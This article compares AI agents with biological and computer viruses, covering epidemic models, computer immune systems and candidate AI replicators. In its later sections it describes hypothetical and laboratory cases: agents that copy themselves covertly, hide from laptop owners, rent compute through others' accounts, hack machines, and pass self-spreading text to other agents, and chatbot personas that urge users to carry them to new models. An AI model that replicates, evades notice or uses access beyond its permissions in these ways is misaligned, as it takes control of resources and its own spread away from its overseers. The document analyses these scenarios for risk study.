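# AI agents compared with computer viruses and biological viruses

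## What are biological viruses, computer viruses and AI agents, and why are they compared?

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it use tools, keep notes and act over many steps. Writers on AI risk often compare such agents with biological viruses, such as influenza, and with computer viruses, because each needs a host. A host is whatever supplies the machinery that a replicator needs, and a replicator is anything whose copies cause further copies. A biological virus cannot multiply without a living cell, a computer virus cannot run without somebody's computer, and many AI agents cannot produce text without a model that a company runs on its own machines. Most AI agents today never copy themselves, so the comparison concerns what some of them could do.

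Writers have drawn the comparison from both biology and computing. In *A Mutating AI Powered Virus* (2026), the programmer who blogs as geohot starts from biology. He points out that today's machines would stop soon after humanity did, because they cannot repair power plants or run chip factories. He therefore expects machine viruses to arrive before machine life, since viruses are not alive but "hijack the machinery of things that are alive". He imagines a small model on a laptop in a coffee shop, with an instruction to live and a network of other computers as possible hosts. This is a thought experiment, and he writes only that one can "almost" see it today. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay posted to the forum LessWrong in March 2026, starts from computing and likens self-copying agents to computer viruses because they too "require a host system".

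### Biological viruses

A biological virus is genetic material (DNA or its relative RNA) in a protein shell, which only the machinery of a living cell can copy. Outside a cell the particle is inert. Its cycle has four stages:

- **Entry.** Proteins on the outside of the particle fit molecules on the surface of certain cells, and the genetic material gets inside.
- **Copying.** The cell has an apparatus for reading genes and building proteins. That apparatus works on the viral genes as it does on the cell's own, and the cell fills with viral proteins and new viral genomes. Some viruses bring a few enzymes along, but the cell provides the energy and the ribosomes, the structures that build protein.
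- **Assembly.** The parts come together into new particles.
- **Release.** The particles leave, in some cases by bursting the cell, and a few of them reach other cells.

A biological virus can be tiny because the cell it infects does much of the work of copying it. The smallpox genome is about 185,000 chemical letters long, as the computer scientist Leonard Adleman notes in *Darwin Turing Dawkins* (2024). At two bits per letter, that is about 46 kilobytes, smaller than many photographs. Adleman puts smallpox's death toll at about one billion people.

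### Computer viruses and worms

The idea of a self-copying machine is older than the term "computer virus". In 1949 the mathematician John von Neumann lectured on self-reproducing automata and described how a program could reproduce itself. In 1971 Bob Thomas, at the American firm BBN, wrote Creeper, an experimental program that moved between large computers on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Ray Tomlinson then made a version that copied itself instead of just moving. Creeper printed a taunting message but did no damage, and it could have reached at most 28 machines, all run by people who knew about the project. By 1982 Elk Cloner, a program written by an American ninth grader, was spreading between Apple computers on floppy disks.

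The name "virus" came from a computer security class that Adleman taught at the University of Southern California. On 3 November 1983 a student, Fred Cohen, brought him an idea for a new kind of threat, a program that would offer users something useful while secretly copying itself. Cohen (1984), in *Experiments with Computer Viruses*, credits Adleman with the word. Adleman has since conceded that the science-fiction writer Gregory Benford had used it years before, and DShield's *Computer viruses are celebrating their 40th birthday (well, 54th, really)* traces Benford's use to a magazine story from May 1970.

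Cohen wrote his first virus in eight hours, for a computer that many people at the university shared. He hid it in a new program for displaying files and announced the program on the system's bulletin board. In each of five trials, the virus gained every privilege on the machine within an hour, and in under thirty minutes on average. As a precaution, Cohen carried out the infections by hand, and he did no damage. The administrators then banned further experiments.

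In *Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1987) gave what became the standard definition of a computer virus, a program that alters other programs so that each comes to include "a possibly evolved copy of itself". When somebody runs an altered program, the viral code also runs and alters another program. A worm copies itself from machine to machine and needs no other program to carry it. Cohen thought it was a mistake to class worms as viruses, because worms spread without infecting anything in his sense of the word.

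Everyday usage ignores this distinction, and so do some specialists. DShield complains that people call any malicious code a virus. An essay on the biological analogy in Communications of the ACM (2020) instead distinguishes the two by how they send out copies, viruses as a broadcast and worms as a chain. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, a newsletter on AI research, announced that self-replicating "AI viruses" had arrived. He was describing a laboratory prototype that breaks into computers and then uses their processors to run the AI model that picks its next targets. By Cohen's distinction it is a worm. The mislabeling matters a little, because a worm does not wait for somebody to run an infected program, as a virus in Cohen's sense does.

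### What an AI agent is made of

OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents, drew a surge of interest starting in late January 2026. It is a useful example because its parts are easy to separate.

The weights are the trained numbers that make up the language model. They usually take up gigabytes to terabytes; *Personality Self-Replicators* estimates one terabyte for a model with 500 billion weights. Running the trained model to produce output is called inference, and it takes computing power every time. OpenClaw contains no weights of its own. The user specifies a model and a model provider in the settings. A model provider is a company that runs a model on its own computers and sells access over the internet.

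The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop to work in. The loop sends text to the model, carries out any action the reply requests (such as opening a file or running a command), adds the result to the text and sends it all back. According to *Agent runtime*, a page of OpenClaw's documentation, the OpenClaw framework supplies this loop and the tools, and assembles the prompt. It can also wake the agent about every half hour, so that the agent acts even when nobody has written to it.

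OpenClaw agents are distinguished from one another by a handful of identity files, small text files that hold an agent's instructions, character and memory. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* lists one file for operating instructions, one for persona and tone, others for the agent's name and facts about its user, and one for long-term memory. The scaffold gives the model these files when a new session begins. The model retains nothing between sessions, so any continuity the agent has comes from the files. *Personality Self-Replicators* estimates their total size at roughly 50 kilobytes, which is one part in twenty million of that terabyte of weights.

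### Whose computers?

Usually no single person or company owns every part of an AI agent. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a web page from a research group at Northeastern University, describes several agents that work for the group's members. One of them, Doug, uses Claude Opus 4. Anthropic owns that model's weights and sells access to the model without releasing them. Two others use Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that anyone may download and run, though running it takes considerable hardware. The scaffold is free and open source, and it runs on virtual machines that the lab rents from Fly.io, a cloud company. The identity files are stored on those machines and presumably belong to whoever set up the agent, although the agents constantly edit them.

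So "running on others' compute" covers two separate things, a machine for the scaffold and inference for the model, and an agent may get each in a different way. Usually a person pays, as in the Bau Lab's arrangement. Hosting can also be free, since several cloud companies give away small amounts of it. An agent can also get hosting through a user's account. *Personality Self-Replicators* describes a hypothetical user, Alice, whose agent rents a second server through her account while she sleeps and starts a copy of itself there. This does no harm because Alice asked for the copy, but the agent could use the same login if she had shared it for another purpose or had stopped paying attention.

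The computing power can also be stolen. In *The first AI agent worm is months away, if that*, Lemmer-Webber (2026) reports that an attacker tampered with Cline, a programming tool, so that it also installed OpenClaw with full access to the machine. The tampered version reached about 4,000 users before anyone detected it. Lemmer-Webber does not quite count it as a worm, which seems right because the tampered package did the spreading rather than the installed agents.

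Of the ways an AI agent can get computing power, only theft closely resembles what a biological virus does when it takes over a cell's ribosomes. An agent that rents computing power through a paid account is less like a virus in this respect.

### What a comparison has to do

Set side by side, the two kinds of virus look like this.

| | Biological virus | Computer virus |
|---|---|---|
| Copied material | DNA or RNA, in most cases thousands to hundreds of thousands of letters | Program code, from a few lines upwards |
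| Host | A living cell of a suitable type | A computer, and on it a program that carries the code |
| Copying machinery | The cell's ribosomes, enzymes and energy | The processor and operating system, with the permissions of whoever runs the program |
| Route of spread | Particles that pass between cells and between bodies | Shared programs, disks, email attachments, networks |
| Source of variation | Random copying errors; exchange of genes between viruses | Changes by human authors, including routines that make the code rewrite itself |
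| Defence | Immunity, vaccination, isolation, drugs | Antivirus scanners, repair of software flaws, limits on sharing |

To compare an AI agent with a virus, we first have to decide which part of the agent gets copied. If it is the identity files, the copied material is a few pages of text and the host includes a model provider. If it is the weights, the material is very large and the host is a machine powerful enough to run them. The copied part could also be something else, such as a message that one agent passes to the next.

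Even a full table of similarities would prove little, because unrelated things can be alike by coincidence. For example, the smallpox genome comes to about 46 kilobytes and an OpenClaw agent's identity files to about 50. Cohen's comparison with disease has a related weakness, because no known disease behaves like the one he describes. He asks the reader to imagine an illness that infects everyone it touches, shows no symptoms, and kills all its victims at the same preset time. The comparison conveys how bad he thought a computer virus could be, but it cannot be evidence that one would be that bad.

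An analogy explains something when the same cause operates on both sides. A plausible shared cause here is that viruses and agents are stored as instructions that something else carries out. A virus's genome can be small because the cell supplies the machinery to carry out its instructions. Cohen observed that computers make no fundamental distinction between data and program, and that information "only has meaning in its interpretation". A file is just text until something treats it as instructions. This is true of a computer virus's code, which a processor runs, and seems to be true of an agent's identity file, which a language model reads. That is why 50 kilobytes can be enough to reproduce a particular agent wherever a suitable model is available.

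How far this gets anyone is open to dispute. Communications of the ACM compares the two kinds of virus by entry, gain, damage and defence, finds a match on most points, and then suggests that the matches may be effects of some common cause, perhaps the general vulnerability of anything that accepts input. If that is all they share, one may conclude that agents can be tampered with from outside. One may not conclude that they would spread like influenza. The essay also finds a plain mismatch: mutation in organisms is random, while changes to a computer virus come from people. (Its author admits to a shallow knowledge of both fields, but this point is not controversial.)

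The analogy should also yield predictions that could turn out false. Smallpox lived only in humans, and vaccination wiped it out. Adleman observes that eradicating it in humans would have achieved little if it had also had another host, as some strains of influenza do in pigs. By analogy, an agent that depends on one company's model should vanish when the company cuts off its access, while an agent that can switch models should survive. This prediction could be wrong, because an agent might switch successfully but work so badly on the new model that its copies fail anyway.

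### Two inferences

People mostly use the comparison to support two conclusions. One is that barriers to spread are low, because the host supplies the expensive part and so someone with little money or skill could release a self-copying agent. The other is that attribution is hard, where attribution means finding out where an attack or agent came from, who made or launched it, and who is responsible for it.

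In 1984, Cohen concluded that computer viruses are easy to write and can be hard to trace. He judged that they "require only minimal expertise to implement", and had some evidence for this. One virus took 26 hours of machine time to develop, and its programmer had never used that type of computer before. Others needed fewer than ten lines of code. Cohen also wrote several viruses so that nobody could identify their source from the system's own records, even after finding the virus. These results come from the shared computers of the early 1980s, whose users had no reason to suspect anything.

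Claims about AI agents are newer and more tentative. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) concludes from laboratory tests that "even low-resourced actors" may soon be able to deploy self-replicating agents. *Personality Self-Replicators* argues that a runaway agent would be hard to notice because, from outside, it would look like any other web application that sends requests to a model. Noticing an agent is a smaller task than identifying who is responsible for it, and evidence about one task is not conclusive about the other.

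Both inferences could be wrong. Barriers would not be low in practice if copies of an agent typically ran out of money or access before they copied themselves again. Attribution would be easier than the comparison suggests if the accounts, payments and logs behind an agent's computing power could usually be traced to a person.

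## How well did the biological comparison work for computer viruses?

Researchers began borrowing ideas from the study of disease soon after Cohen's experiments. Over four decades of malware (software written to do harm, including viruses and worms), some of these ideas have worked better than others. The mathematics of epidemics was very useful. It explained why most computer viruses never spread, and it needed only modest changes to fit many of those that did. Attempts to build immune systems for computers had mixed results. So far, almost no evidence supports the expectation that computer viruses would evolve on their own.

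### The epidemic model

In 1991 Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM published the first complete mathematical treatment of how computer viruses spread, according to Serazzi and Zanero's *Computer Virus Propagation Models*. The model leaves out how a virus works and treats each machine as either infected or clean. Each day an infected machine has some chance of passing the virus on (the birth rate) and some chance that its owner will notice and remove it (the death rate). A machine that has been cleaned can be infected again. Epidemiologists call this an SIS model, for susceptible, infected, susceptible.

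The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new infections that one infection causes. Suppose an infected machine infects 0.5 others a day when nearly all other machines are clean, and its owner cleans it after 4 days on average. Then R is 0.5 × 4 = 2, and the virus spreads. As it spreads, more of its attempts reach machines that are already infected, so its growth slows. Once half of all machines are infected, half of the attempts fail, each infection causes one more on average, and the number of infected machines holds steady.

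If *i* is the infected share of machines, *b* the birth rate and *d* the death rate, then *i* changes at the rate *b·i*(1 − *i*) − *d·i*. That rate is zero when *i* = 1 − *d/b*, or 1 − 1/R. If R is 2, this means half the machines are infected.

If owners clean their machines after 1.5 days instead, R falls to 0.75. Ten infections then lead to about 7.5 more, those lead to about 5.6, and the virus dies out. The dividing line at R = 1 is called the epidemic threshold. A virus above the threshold can still die out by chance. If cleaning is equally likely on every day, a virus with an R of 2 that starts on one machine has a one in two chance of dying out before it spreads widely.

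*Computer Viruses: A Global Perspective* (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995) reports IBM's data on six years of incidents among several hundred thousand PCs, mostly in large companies. Thousands of viruses existed for DOS, the operating system most PCs then ran, but fewer than 10% of them appeared in an incident among these PCs. Ten viruses caused over two thirds of the incidents in one year. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (Kephart and White, 1993) attributes the rarity of the rest partly to many viruses falling below the epidemic threshold.

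Cohen had shown that almost anyone could write a virus, and by the mid-1990s people were writing three or four new ones a day, but most of them never spread widely. So a replicator can be easy to make even if the barriers to spreading it are high.

Almost thirty years later, Yom-Tov, Levy and Rubin (2019) were still applying epidemic models to real malware data in *Modeling infection methods of computer malware in the presence of vaccinations*.

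### Who is in contact with whom

The simple model predicted that successful viruses would be much more common than they were. With R at 2, half the world's computers should have been infected. In fact, well-prepared organizations had about one incident per quarter for every thousand PCs. For a virus to level off at one infected machine in a thousand, R would have to be about 1.001. It is hard to believe that hundreds of viruses written by unconnected people all had an R just above 1.

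The most likely problem is the simplest model's assumption that an infected machine is equally likely to infect any other machine in the world. But in 1991, people mostly swapped disks with a few colleagues. Kephart and White knew this, so they put their model on a network. They made its links one-way because software flows more from dealers to users than back. According to Serazzi and Zanero's summary of that work, the fewer links each machine has, the more slowly a virus spreads and the more likely it is that there will be no epidemic.

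Local exchange slows a virus further, because once everyone in an office has it, most of their swaps are with each other and don't spread it. Growth can then be roughly linear instead of exponential. Estimates of actual growth differ. Spafford (1994), in *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life*, said the number of infected systems roughly doubled each year, but acknowledged that accurate figures were hard to get. White and colleagues counted incidents in a fixed population, which is better evidence, and concluded that almost nothing about viruses was growing exponentially.

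By the late 1990s viruses traveled by email, and the networks they spread through had a different structure. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani (2001), in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, studied networks in which most machines have few links and a few, called hubs, have very many. They ran the same infect, clean and reinfect model on simulated networks of up to 8.5 million machines, with an average of six links per machine. They found that the threshold disappeared, so some infection persisted however weakly the virus spread.

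Hubs, the machines with many links, can keep a virus going even when the typical machine infects fewer than one other. Many links lead to a hub, so it catches the virus early and soon catches it again after being cleaned. It also passes the virus to many other machines.

However, the persistent infection affects few machines at any one time. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani derive an infected share of about 2*e*^(−1/(3λ)) for their network, where λ is the rate of infection along each link divided by the rate of cleaning. At λ = 0.05, a virus would die out if every machine had exactly six links, because each infection would cause at most about 0.05 × 6 = 0.3 others. With hubs, it persists on about 0.25% of machines. At λ = 0.1, the share is about 7%. So a wide range of weak viruses can survive at very low levels, and we don't need to assume that their writers all hit the same value of R.

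Of 814 viruses recorded from February 1996 to March 2000, many disappeared within two months. The survivors declined slowly, with typical lifetimes of about 14 months for some kinds and 6 to 9 months for others. Antivirus software could usually deal with a new virus within days or weeks of the first report, but most people didn't apply the fix until long afterward.

It is less certain how well the zero-threshold result fits real networks. *The Spread of Viruses and Bugs in Self Organizing Networks* (2011) notes that any network of finite size has a threshold above zero. In *Epidemic threshold in structured scale-free networks*, Eguíluz and Klemm found that clustering, where a machine's contacts are also in contact with each other, helps protect a network with hubs. The internet has a good deal of clustering. Lloyd, a researcher who had published related work, pointed out to eWeek that in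 this model a machine can catch the same virus repeatedly and go on spreading it. In practice, a repaired machine is often immune. Hubs clearly help a virus spread, but a threshold of exactly zero is probably an artifact of an idealized network.

### Uniform hosts

Worms restored the random mixing that the simple model assumes. Code Red, released in July 2001, chose internet addresses at random, so an infected server could reach almost any other server. Its second version infected about 359,000 machines in about 14 hours, and its growth followed the S-shaped curve that the model predicts. In January 2003 another worm, Slammer, doubled every 8.5 seconds and reached over 90% of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes. The simple model fits only the early part of Slammer's growth, and Serazzi and Zanero extended it to include the behavior of the internet's infrastructure. Human defenders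 cannot react within ten minutes. *Biological Aspects of Computer Virology* says more generally that people can identify and neutralize many types of malicious code, but often too late to stop the spread.

Each worm depended on many servers running the same software with the same flaw. Farmers have a similar problem when they plant a single variety of crop. In the model, uniformity is dangerous because R counts only contacts with hosts that the virus can infect. If only 40% of machines run the software that the virus above needs, and contacts are random, its R falls from 2 to 0.8 and it dies out. Vaccinating 60% of a population against a disease with an R of 2 has the same effect.

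Repairs reduce the number of suitable hosts in the same way. When Code Red became active again on 1 August, it peaked at 275,000 machines, fewer than in its first outbreak, and Serazzi and Zanero thought this was probably because owners had repaired their machines in the meantime. But repairs only help if people install them, and Slammer spread through a flaw whose repair had been available since the previous July.

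A virus that needs one kind of host is also vulnerable to changes in that host. White and colleagues traced several of these extinctions:

- **Brain** spread when people started their computers from floppy disks. It faded once most PCs started from a hard disk.
- **Stoned** could copy itself only to disks in a PC's first floppy drive, and it had begun on 5.25-inch disks. As PCs switched to 3.5-inch drives, it had fewer and fewer places to go.
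- **Jerusalem** infected program files. Windows often would not start on a machine with a virus of this type, so owners got rid of the virus whether or not they knew they had one.

In 1994 the IBM group predicted from this that viruses in program files would keep declining, while viruses in the boot sector, the part of a disk that starts the computer, would keep rising. By the second quarter of 1995, boot-sector viruses caused nearly 90% of incidents. The group sold antivirus software and would have liked to credit it for the decline in program-file viruses, but those viruses were no easier to detect than the boot-sector ones. The group concluded that the computing environment had mattered more than antivirus software.

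This is probably the biological comparison at its best. Brain, like smallpox, was vulnerable because it had only one kind of host.

### Computer immune systems

Kephart also worked on defense. In *A Biologically Inspired Immune System for Computers*, he warned that increasing connections between computers would let viruses spread much faster. He and his colleagues wanted a system that could respond without waiting for a person. Arnold, Chess and colleagues, in *Automatic immune system for computers and computer networks*, a patent assigned to IBM, set out how it would work:

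1. The system watches a computer for unusual behavior and scans it for viruses that are already known.
2. If it suspects an unknown virus, it puts out decoy programs for the virus to infect.
3. It examines the captured samples for stretches of code that are unlikely to vary from copy to copy.
4. It extracts a signature from them, a pattern by which a scanner can recognize the virus, and adds it to a database.

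The signature corresponds to an antibody and the database to immune memory. Arnold and colleagues also wanted one machine's infection to protect the rest of its network, whereas one body's infection cannot protect other bodies without a vaccine. Difficult cases would go to a human expert.

Stephanie Forrest, at the University of New Mexico, and her colleagues copied the body more closely, using T cells as their model. These are immune cells whose receptors form through a partly random process. *An Immunological Approach to Change Detection Theory* explains that T cells mature in the thymus, an organ that destroys any that bind to the body's own proteins. The rest go on to recognize foreign material. Forrest's program generates random patterns, discards those that match the files it is protecting, and keeps the others as detectors. If a detector later matches something in those files, the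 files have changed. The program needs no list of known viruses, so in principle it can detect a new one. Forrest's group later applied the same distinction between self and other to running programs. They recorded which services each program normally requests from the operating system and treated unfamiliar patterns as suspect.

The IBM design came closer to what people ended up using. Antivirus companies came to work in roughly the same way, capturing each new virus, extracting a signature and sending it to every customer. Little of that is distinctively biological, though. Kephart and White had more direct success with what they called a "kill signal", in which whoever finds an infected machine also checks the machines it has been in contact with. Organizations that adopted a policy based on a similar principle did well with it. This is contact tracing, which comes from public health rather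 than immunology.

Forrest's approach led to a lot of research but more modest practical results. Forrest and Beauchemin (2006), in *Computer Immunology*, claim only that artificial immune systems have solved practical problems such as computer security "in some cases". False alarms were a persistent problem. A computer's normal state changes whenever somebody installs or updates a program, while a body's own proteins change much less. A body can also survive killing some healthy cells by mistake, but most people would not accept a defense that deleted healthy files at the same rate.

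### Where the variation came from

Influenza changes because copying errors produce variants, and the variants that spread better leave more copies. Computers copy files almost perfectly, so people had to create almost all new versions of computer viruses.

Spafford found over a dozen variants of some PC viruses, some differing by only two or three instructions. Programmers had made the changes, usually to get past antivirus software or to do a different kind of damage. The original version of Code Red, for example, spread slowly because a mistake made all its copies try the same addresses in the same order. A second version, without the mistake, caused the large outbreak. In a chart of infections, this bug fix would look just like a mutation that raised the reproduction number.

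Some computer viruses rewrite themselves, but this changes only how they look and leaves their function the same. A polymorphic virus encrypts each copy differently so that a scanner cannot rely on one fixed pattern. A metamorphic virus replaces its own instructions with different ones that have the same effect. Simile, a metamorphic Windows virus that appeared in 2002, used about 90% of its code for this rewriting. Spafford noted that polymorphic viruses vary at random in structure but keep the same function, and that a human author creates even the pattern of variation.

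A more recent comparison supports his point, although it was meant to show the similarities. *Viewing biological and computer viruses as manifestations of games* (Kostadimas, Kastampolidou and Andronikos, 2022) likens VirLock, a computer virus that locks people's files for ransom, to a virus that infects bacteria. VirLock wraps its working code in layers that change with every infection, but the working code usually stays the same unless somebody alters it. An earlier version of the paper, *Correlation of biological and computer viruses through evolutionary game theory* (2021), explains that the creator can see how well the virus is doing and release a stronger version.

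The closest thing to natural variation in Spafford's account is a pair of Macintosh virus strains that sometimes combined into infections unlike either parent. These hybrids usually could not reproduce, and he did not count them as evolution. He thought a virus that could really evolve would have to be many orders of magnitude larger than most of the programs it infected. That was a guess about the computers of 1994, and size is a much smaller obstacle now. A more lasting obstacle is that machine code is fragile, and a random change is far more likely to break a program than to improve it. (An agent's identity files are ordinary prose, which survives small changes much better, so agents may differ here.)

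### Are computer viruses alive?

Spafford approached this question by going through a published list of nine properties of life. Computer viruses do well on several of them. They store a description of themselves, they interact with their surroundings, and their numbers grow. He gave three main reasons for concluding that they are nevertheless not alive:

- **Reproduction.** The computer does the copying, and the virus is only the instructions. By the same reasoning, he argued, the blueprints for a photocopier could count as reproducing themselves.
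- **Metabolism.** The computer uses the energy, and it would use just as much if it were running a game instead.
- **Evolution.** Every change in how viruses behave came from a programmer.

Koh and Ling (2013), in *On the Liveliness of Artificial Life*, judge all computer viruses to be at least as alive as biological viruses, and suggest that those which load before the operating system may be as alive as bacteria. They combine two earlier accounts of life. One is a list of seven requirements, including a program, the ability to change that program, and a source of energy. The other is the biologist Patrick Forterre's argument that a biological virus is alive because it turns the cell it infects into a viral organism. Koh and Ling say a computer virus does the same to a computer. They also report that Spafford argued computer viruses are alive, but he concluded that they are not.

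Koh and Ling make the stronger argument on reproduction and metabolism, at least if the comparison is with biological viruses. Smallpox is also a set of instructions that something else carries out and supplies with energy, so Spafford's photocopier objection would rule it out too. Their case is weakest on evolution. They count self-modifying code as a virus changing its own program, without addressing Spafford's distinction between a new disguise and a new ability. Smallpox could acquire new abilities without anyone's help, but none of the computer viruses described here did.

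Fortunately, little else depends on the answer. White and colleagues could predict which viruses would decline without deciding whether any of them was alive.

### Origin and purpose

The ideas from biology that carried over best are about populations. The epidemic threshold, the effect of hubs and the danger of uniform hosts all depend on how often copies reach new hosts and how quickly they are removed, not on whether the copies are made of RNA or machine code.

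Biology was a much poorer guide to where computer viruses come from and what they do to their hosts. Unlike a biological virus, a computer virus may have any purpose its author chooses. Code Red's author programmed it to stop spreading at midnight on 20 July and attack a website instead, and to resume spreading on the first of the next month. No epidemic model could have predicted that from the infection curve. Cohen's imaginary disease, which kills at a preset time, fairly describes how some computer viruses work.

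The Michelangelo virus was one of these. It erased data only on 6 March, and before that date in 1992 the news carried predictions that it would wipe out hundreds of thousands of computers, and then millions. White and colleagues' research at the time indicated that the virus was not very common, and they estimated that about as many machines would lose their disks to ordinary hardware failure that day as to the virus. Very little happened on the day. People had inferred that a virus able to do so much damage must also be widespread, but its author had chosen the damage, and that choice did not affect its reproduction number.

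Unlike natural epidemics, computer viruses also have authors. Epidemiologists can often work out where an outbreak began and how it spread, and similar methods can help trace a worm, but they were not designed to establish who wrote it or why. The comparison with disease therefore offers little guidance on attribution.

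## Which part of an AI agent plays the role of the virus?

Comparing AI agents to viruses could refer to any of four things that might multiply: a model's weights, an agent's identity files, a text that agents pass to one another, or a persona (the character a model takes on in conversation) that people carry from chat to chat. Each needs a different host. The comparison fits the last three, which travel as text, fairly well, but it fits the weights less well because they bring much of their own machinery with them.

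### The coffee-shop virus

The plainest statement of the virus picture is an essay that the programmer George Hotz posted in April 2026 under the name geohot. In it, the model on his laptop in a coffee shop is a 27-billion-weight Qwen, one of a family of open-weight models. Copies spread to the other laptops on the shop's Wi-Fi, and the owners take them home. Each copy waits until the laptop's owner walks away, so that nobody notices the fans. Eventually one reaches an employer's network and rents a cloud machine at the employer's expense to run a bigger Qwen. The small model sends the bigger one an account of its journey, and the bigger one recruits others through Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, until thousands of them are pooling what they have stolen.

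The part of the agent that gets copied changes during the story. In the coffee shop, it seems to be the weights, since every infected laptop ends up running its own Qwen. But the laptops may not need to send each other the weights. Anyone can download Qwen, so a newly infected laptop could get the model from a public site and would need to receive only the prompt that tells it to live and spread. The bigger Qwen has different weights and receives only text from the small one: a story and a mission. The recruits on Moltbook receive only a message.

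### Four candidates

| What multiplies | Host | What does the copying | What it cannot do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A machine powerful enough to run the model | The operating system and the network, when an agent or a person tells them to | Produce any output, without software to run them |
| Identity files | A server for the scaffold, and a model that is usually on a provider's machines | The running agent, with the tools its scaffold supplies | Have any effect, without a model to read them |
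| Text passed between agents | An agent that reads it | That agent's model, which writes it into new messages and files | Reach an agent that never reads other agents' messages or files |
| Persona carried by people | A person, and the model that person chats with | The model writes the prompts, and the person pastes or posts them | Open a new chat or move to another model |

Weight replication means that an agent installs a working copy of a model's weights on another machine. According to *Personality Self-Replicators*, this is hard for current models with private weights, partly because the files are so large and partly because some companies have started to guard against it. Open-weight models avoid the second problem, and the research worm Clark described runs such models.

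A model's weights are the part of an AI agent that least resembles a biological virus. A virus depends on the cell's ribosomes to carry out its instructions, and the closest thing to a ribosome in an AI agent is the model, which turns instructions into actions. A replicator that copies the weights brings its own model, so it is more like a bacterium, which has its own ribosomes. It still needs someone's hardware and electricity, much as a bacterium needs a habitat and food, but it doesn't need anyone's permission to use a model.

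### An agent that copies only its files

A personality self-replicator is an agent that copies only its identity files and keeps using a model that someone else runs. A writer who posts as eggsyntax coined the term in *Personality Self-Replicators* in March 2026. In a later note, eggsyntax credits the idea to RepliBench, a set of tests that the UK's AI Security Institute published in April 2025.

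In the essay's example, Alice asks her agent, BobClaw, to copy itself to a rented server. Once it has the server, BobClaw installs the OpenClaw software there, copies its identity files across and starts the new agent. The two agents have the same personality and much the same aims.

Only the identity files had to come from the first agent. The OpenClaw software, which at the time consisted of about 8,000 files containing 4.7 million words, came from a public website. The model did not move, and both BobClaws can send requests to the same provider. The identity files correspond to the virus's genome, and the model corresponds to the ribosomes that read it.

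The match is imperfect in two ways. BobClaw could choose a hosting company, notice that an installation had failed and try again, whereas a viral genome does not choose where it goes next. BobClaw also sets up a new agent on an empty server, while a virus takes over an existing cell that was doing something else.

eggsyntax thinks this combination of abilities is new. AI models can plan, but they have trouble copying themselves. Computer viruses copy themselves easily and cannot plan or adapt. Memes and the personas that people carry need humans to spread them. A personality self-replicator could plan, copy itself easily and spread without human help. That seems right about the copying, but each copy also needs inference for as long as it runs, and somebody has to pay for that.

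### How much has to move

The candidates differ greatly in size. The table gives the time each would take to upload at 10 megabits a second, eggsyntax's figure for a slow home connection.

| | Size | Time at 10 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Slammer worm | 404 bytes | 0.0003 seconds |
| Coronavirus genome | 7.5 KB | 0.006 seconds |
| One agent's identity files | About 50 KB | 0.04 seconds |
| Identity files with a long history and notes | 1 MB | About a second |
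| Model with 27 billion weights | 54 GB | 12 hours |
| Model with 500 billion weights | 1 TB | About 9 days |

The coronavirus is included only to compare sizes, since it does not spread over computer networks. According to *Understanding genomic diversity, pan-genome, and evolution of SARS-CoV-2*, the reference genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 has 29,903 chemical letters. At two bits per letter, that is about 7.5 KB. The model sizes assume 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight.

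*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) gives Slammer's size as 376 bytes, or 404 with the required addressing information. Its small size helped it spread fast, because the whole worm fitted into a single packet, the unit in which computers send data over the internet, and an infected machine could send it without waiting for a reply. Early in the outbreak, the average infected machine tried about 4,000 addresses a second. Code Red, a 4 KB worm, had to wait for an answer from each address. Code Red infections doubled about every 37 minutes, compared with every 8.5 seconds for Slammer.

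Identity files are much larger than Slammer but slightly smaller than Nimda, another worm, which Moore and colleagues put at 60 KB. At these sizes, upload time hardly matters, because renting and setting up a server takes an agent far longer.

Copying weights takes long enough to matter, but often less time than the table suggests. A gigabit connection, a hundred times faster than the one in the table, would carry the smaller model in about 7 minutes and the larger one in a little over 2 hours. People who run a model on a laptop also tend to use a compressed version. With 4 bits for each weight instead of 16, Hotz's 27-billion-weight model shrinks to 13.5 GB and would take 3 hours on the slow connection. A large file therefore delays the copying and makes it easier to notice, but doesn't rule it out. Finding a machine that can run the model may well be harder than sending the file to it.

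Like a biological virus, Slammer could be small because its hosts supplied the rest of what it needed. Its targets already ran the Microsoft database software it depended on. The table leaves out everything the host has to supply, so it doesn't rank the total resources each one needs to spread.

### Texts that agents pass on

A mind virus is text that leads an agent reading it to pass it on to other agents. *Mind Viruses* (2026) describes its life cycle in experiments. One agent starts with the text in its instructions and sends it to others in messages. Those agents may also write it into files, where it remains after their working memory is wiped.

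Self-copying text is probably the closest match to a biological virus. The text takes over an agent that somebody else set up for another purpose, and the agent's model then produces new copies of the text. This doesn't create a new agent, just as influenza doesn't create a new cell when it infects one.

The same text could also travel with an agent's identity files. If it gets into the files that BobClaw copies to a new server, the second BobClaw has it from the start. Some biological viruses similarly insert their genes into a cell's DNA, so the cell copies them whenever it divides. An outbreak among agents could therefore involve two replicators at once, the agent and the text. Deleting the agents that carry the text would not remove the messages they had already sent.

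### Personas that people carry

Adele Lopez described the human-carried version in the 2025 essay *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, after looking by hand through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts, mostly on Reddit. From about April 2025, many users reported that their chatbot, usually ChatGPT running GPT-4o, had "awakened". These users began to post on behalf of the chatbot's persona, and their posts kept returning to the same themes, above all spirals. Lopez calls these characters Spiral Personas.

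Two kinds of text help these personas spread. A seed is a short prompt meant to bring one out in someone else's chat. Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, a later version, and a similar persona appeared about half the time. A spore is a record of one particular persona that lets its user revive it in a new chat or with another company's model. Most people made spores for their own use, but some shared them widely. The chatbot itself often suggested the move to another model.

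Lopez calls the relationship parasitic when it harms the user, and she thinks most of the cases she saw were harmful. A commenter objected that parasites do not usually have willing hosts. The commenter said these users apparently believed they were helping a sentient being in trouble, and anyone who believed that might post strange texts too. The commenter compared her account to describing Christianity as an infectious kind of writing without mentioning what Christians believe. Lopez replied that the host's motives don't settle whether the relationship is parasitic, because an ant infected with a behavior-changing fungus might also feel happy and want to share the feeling.

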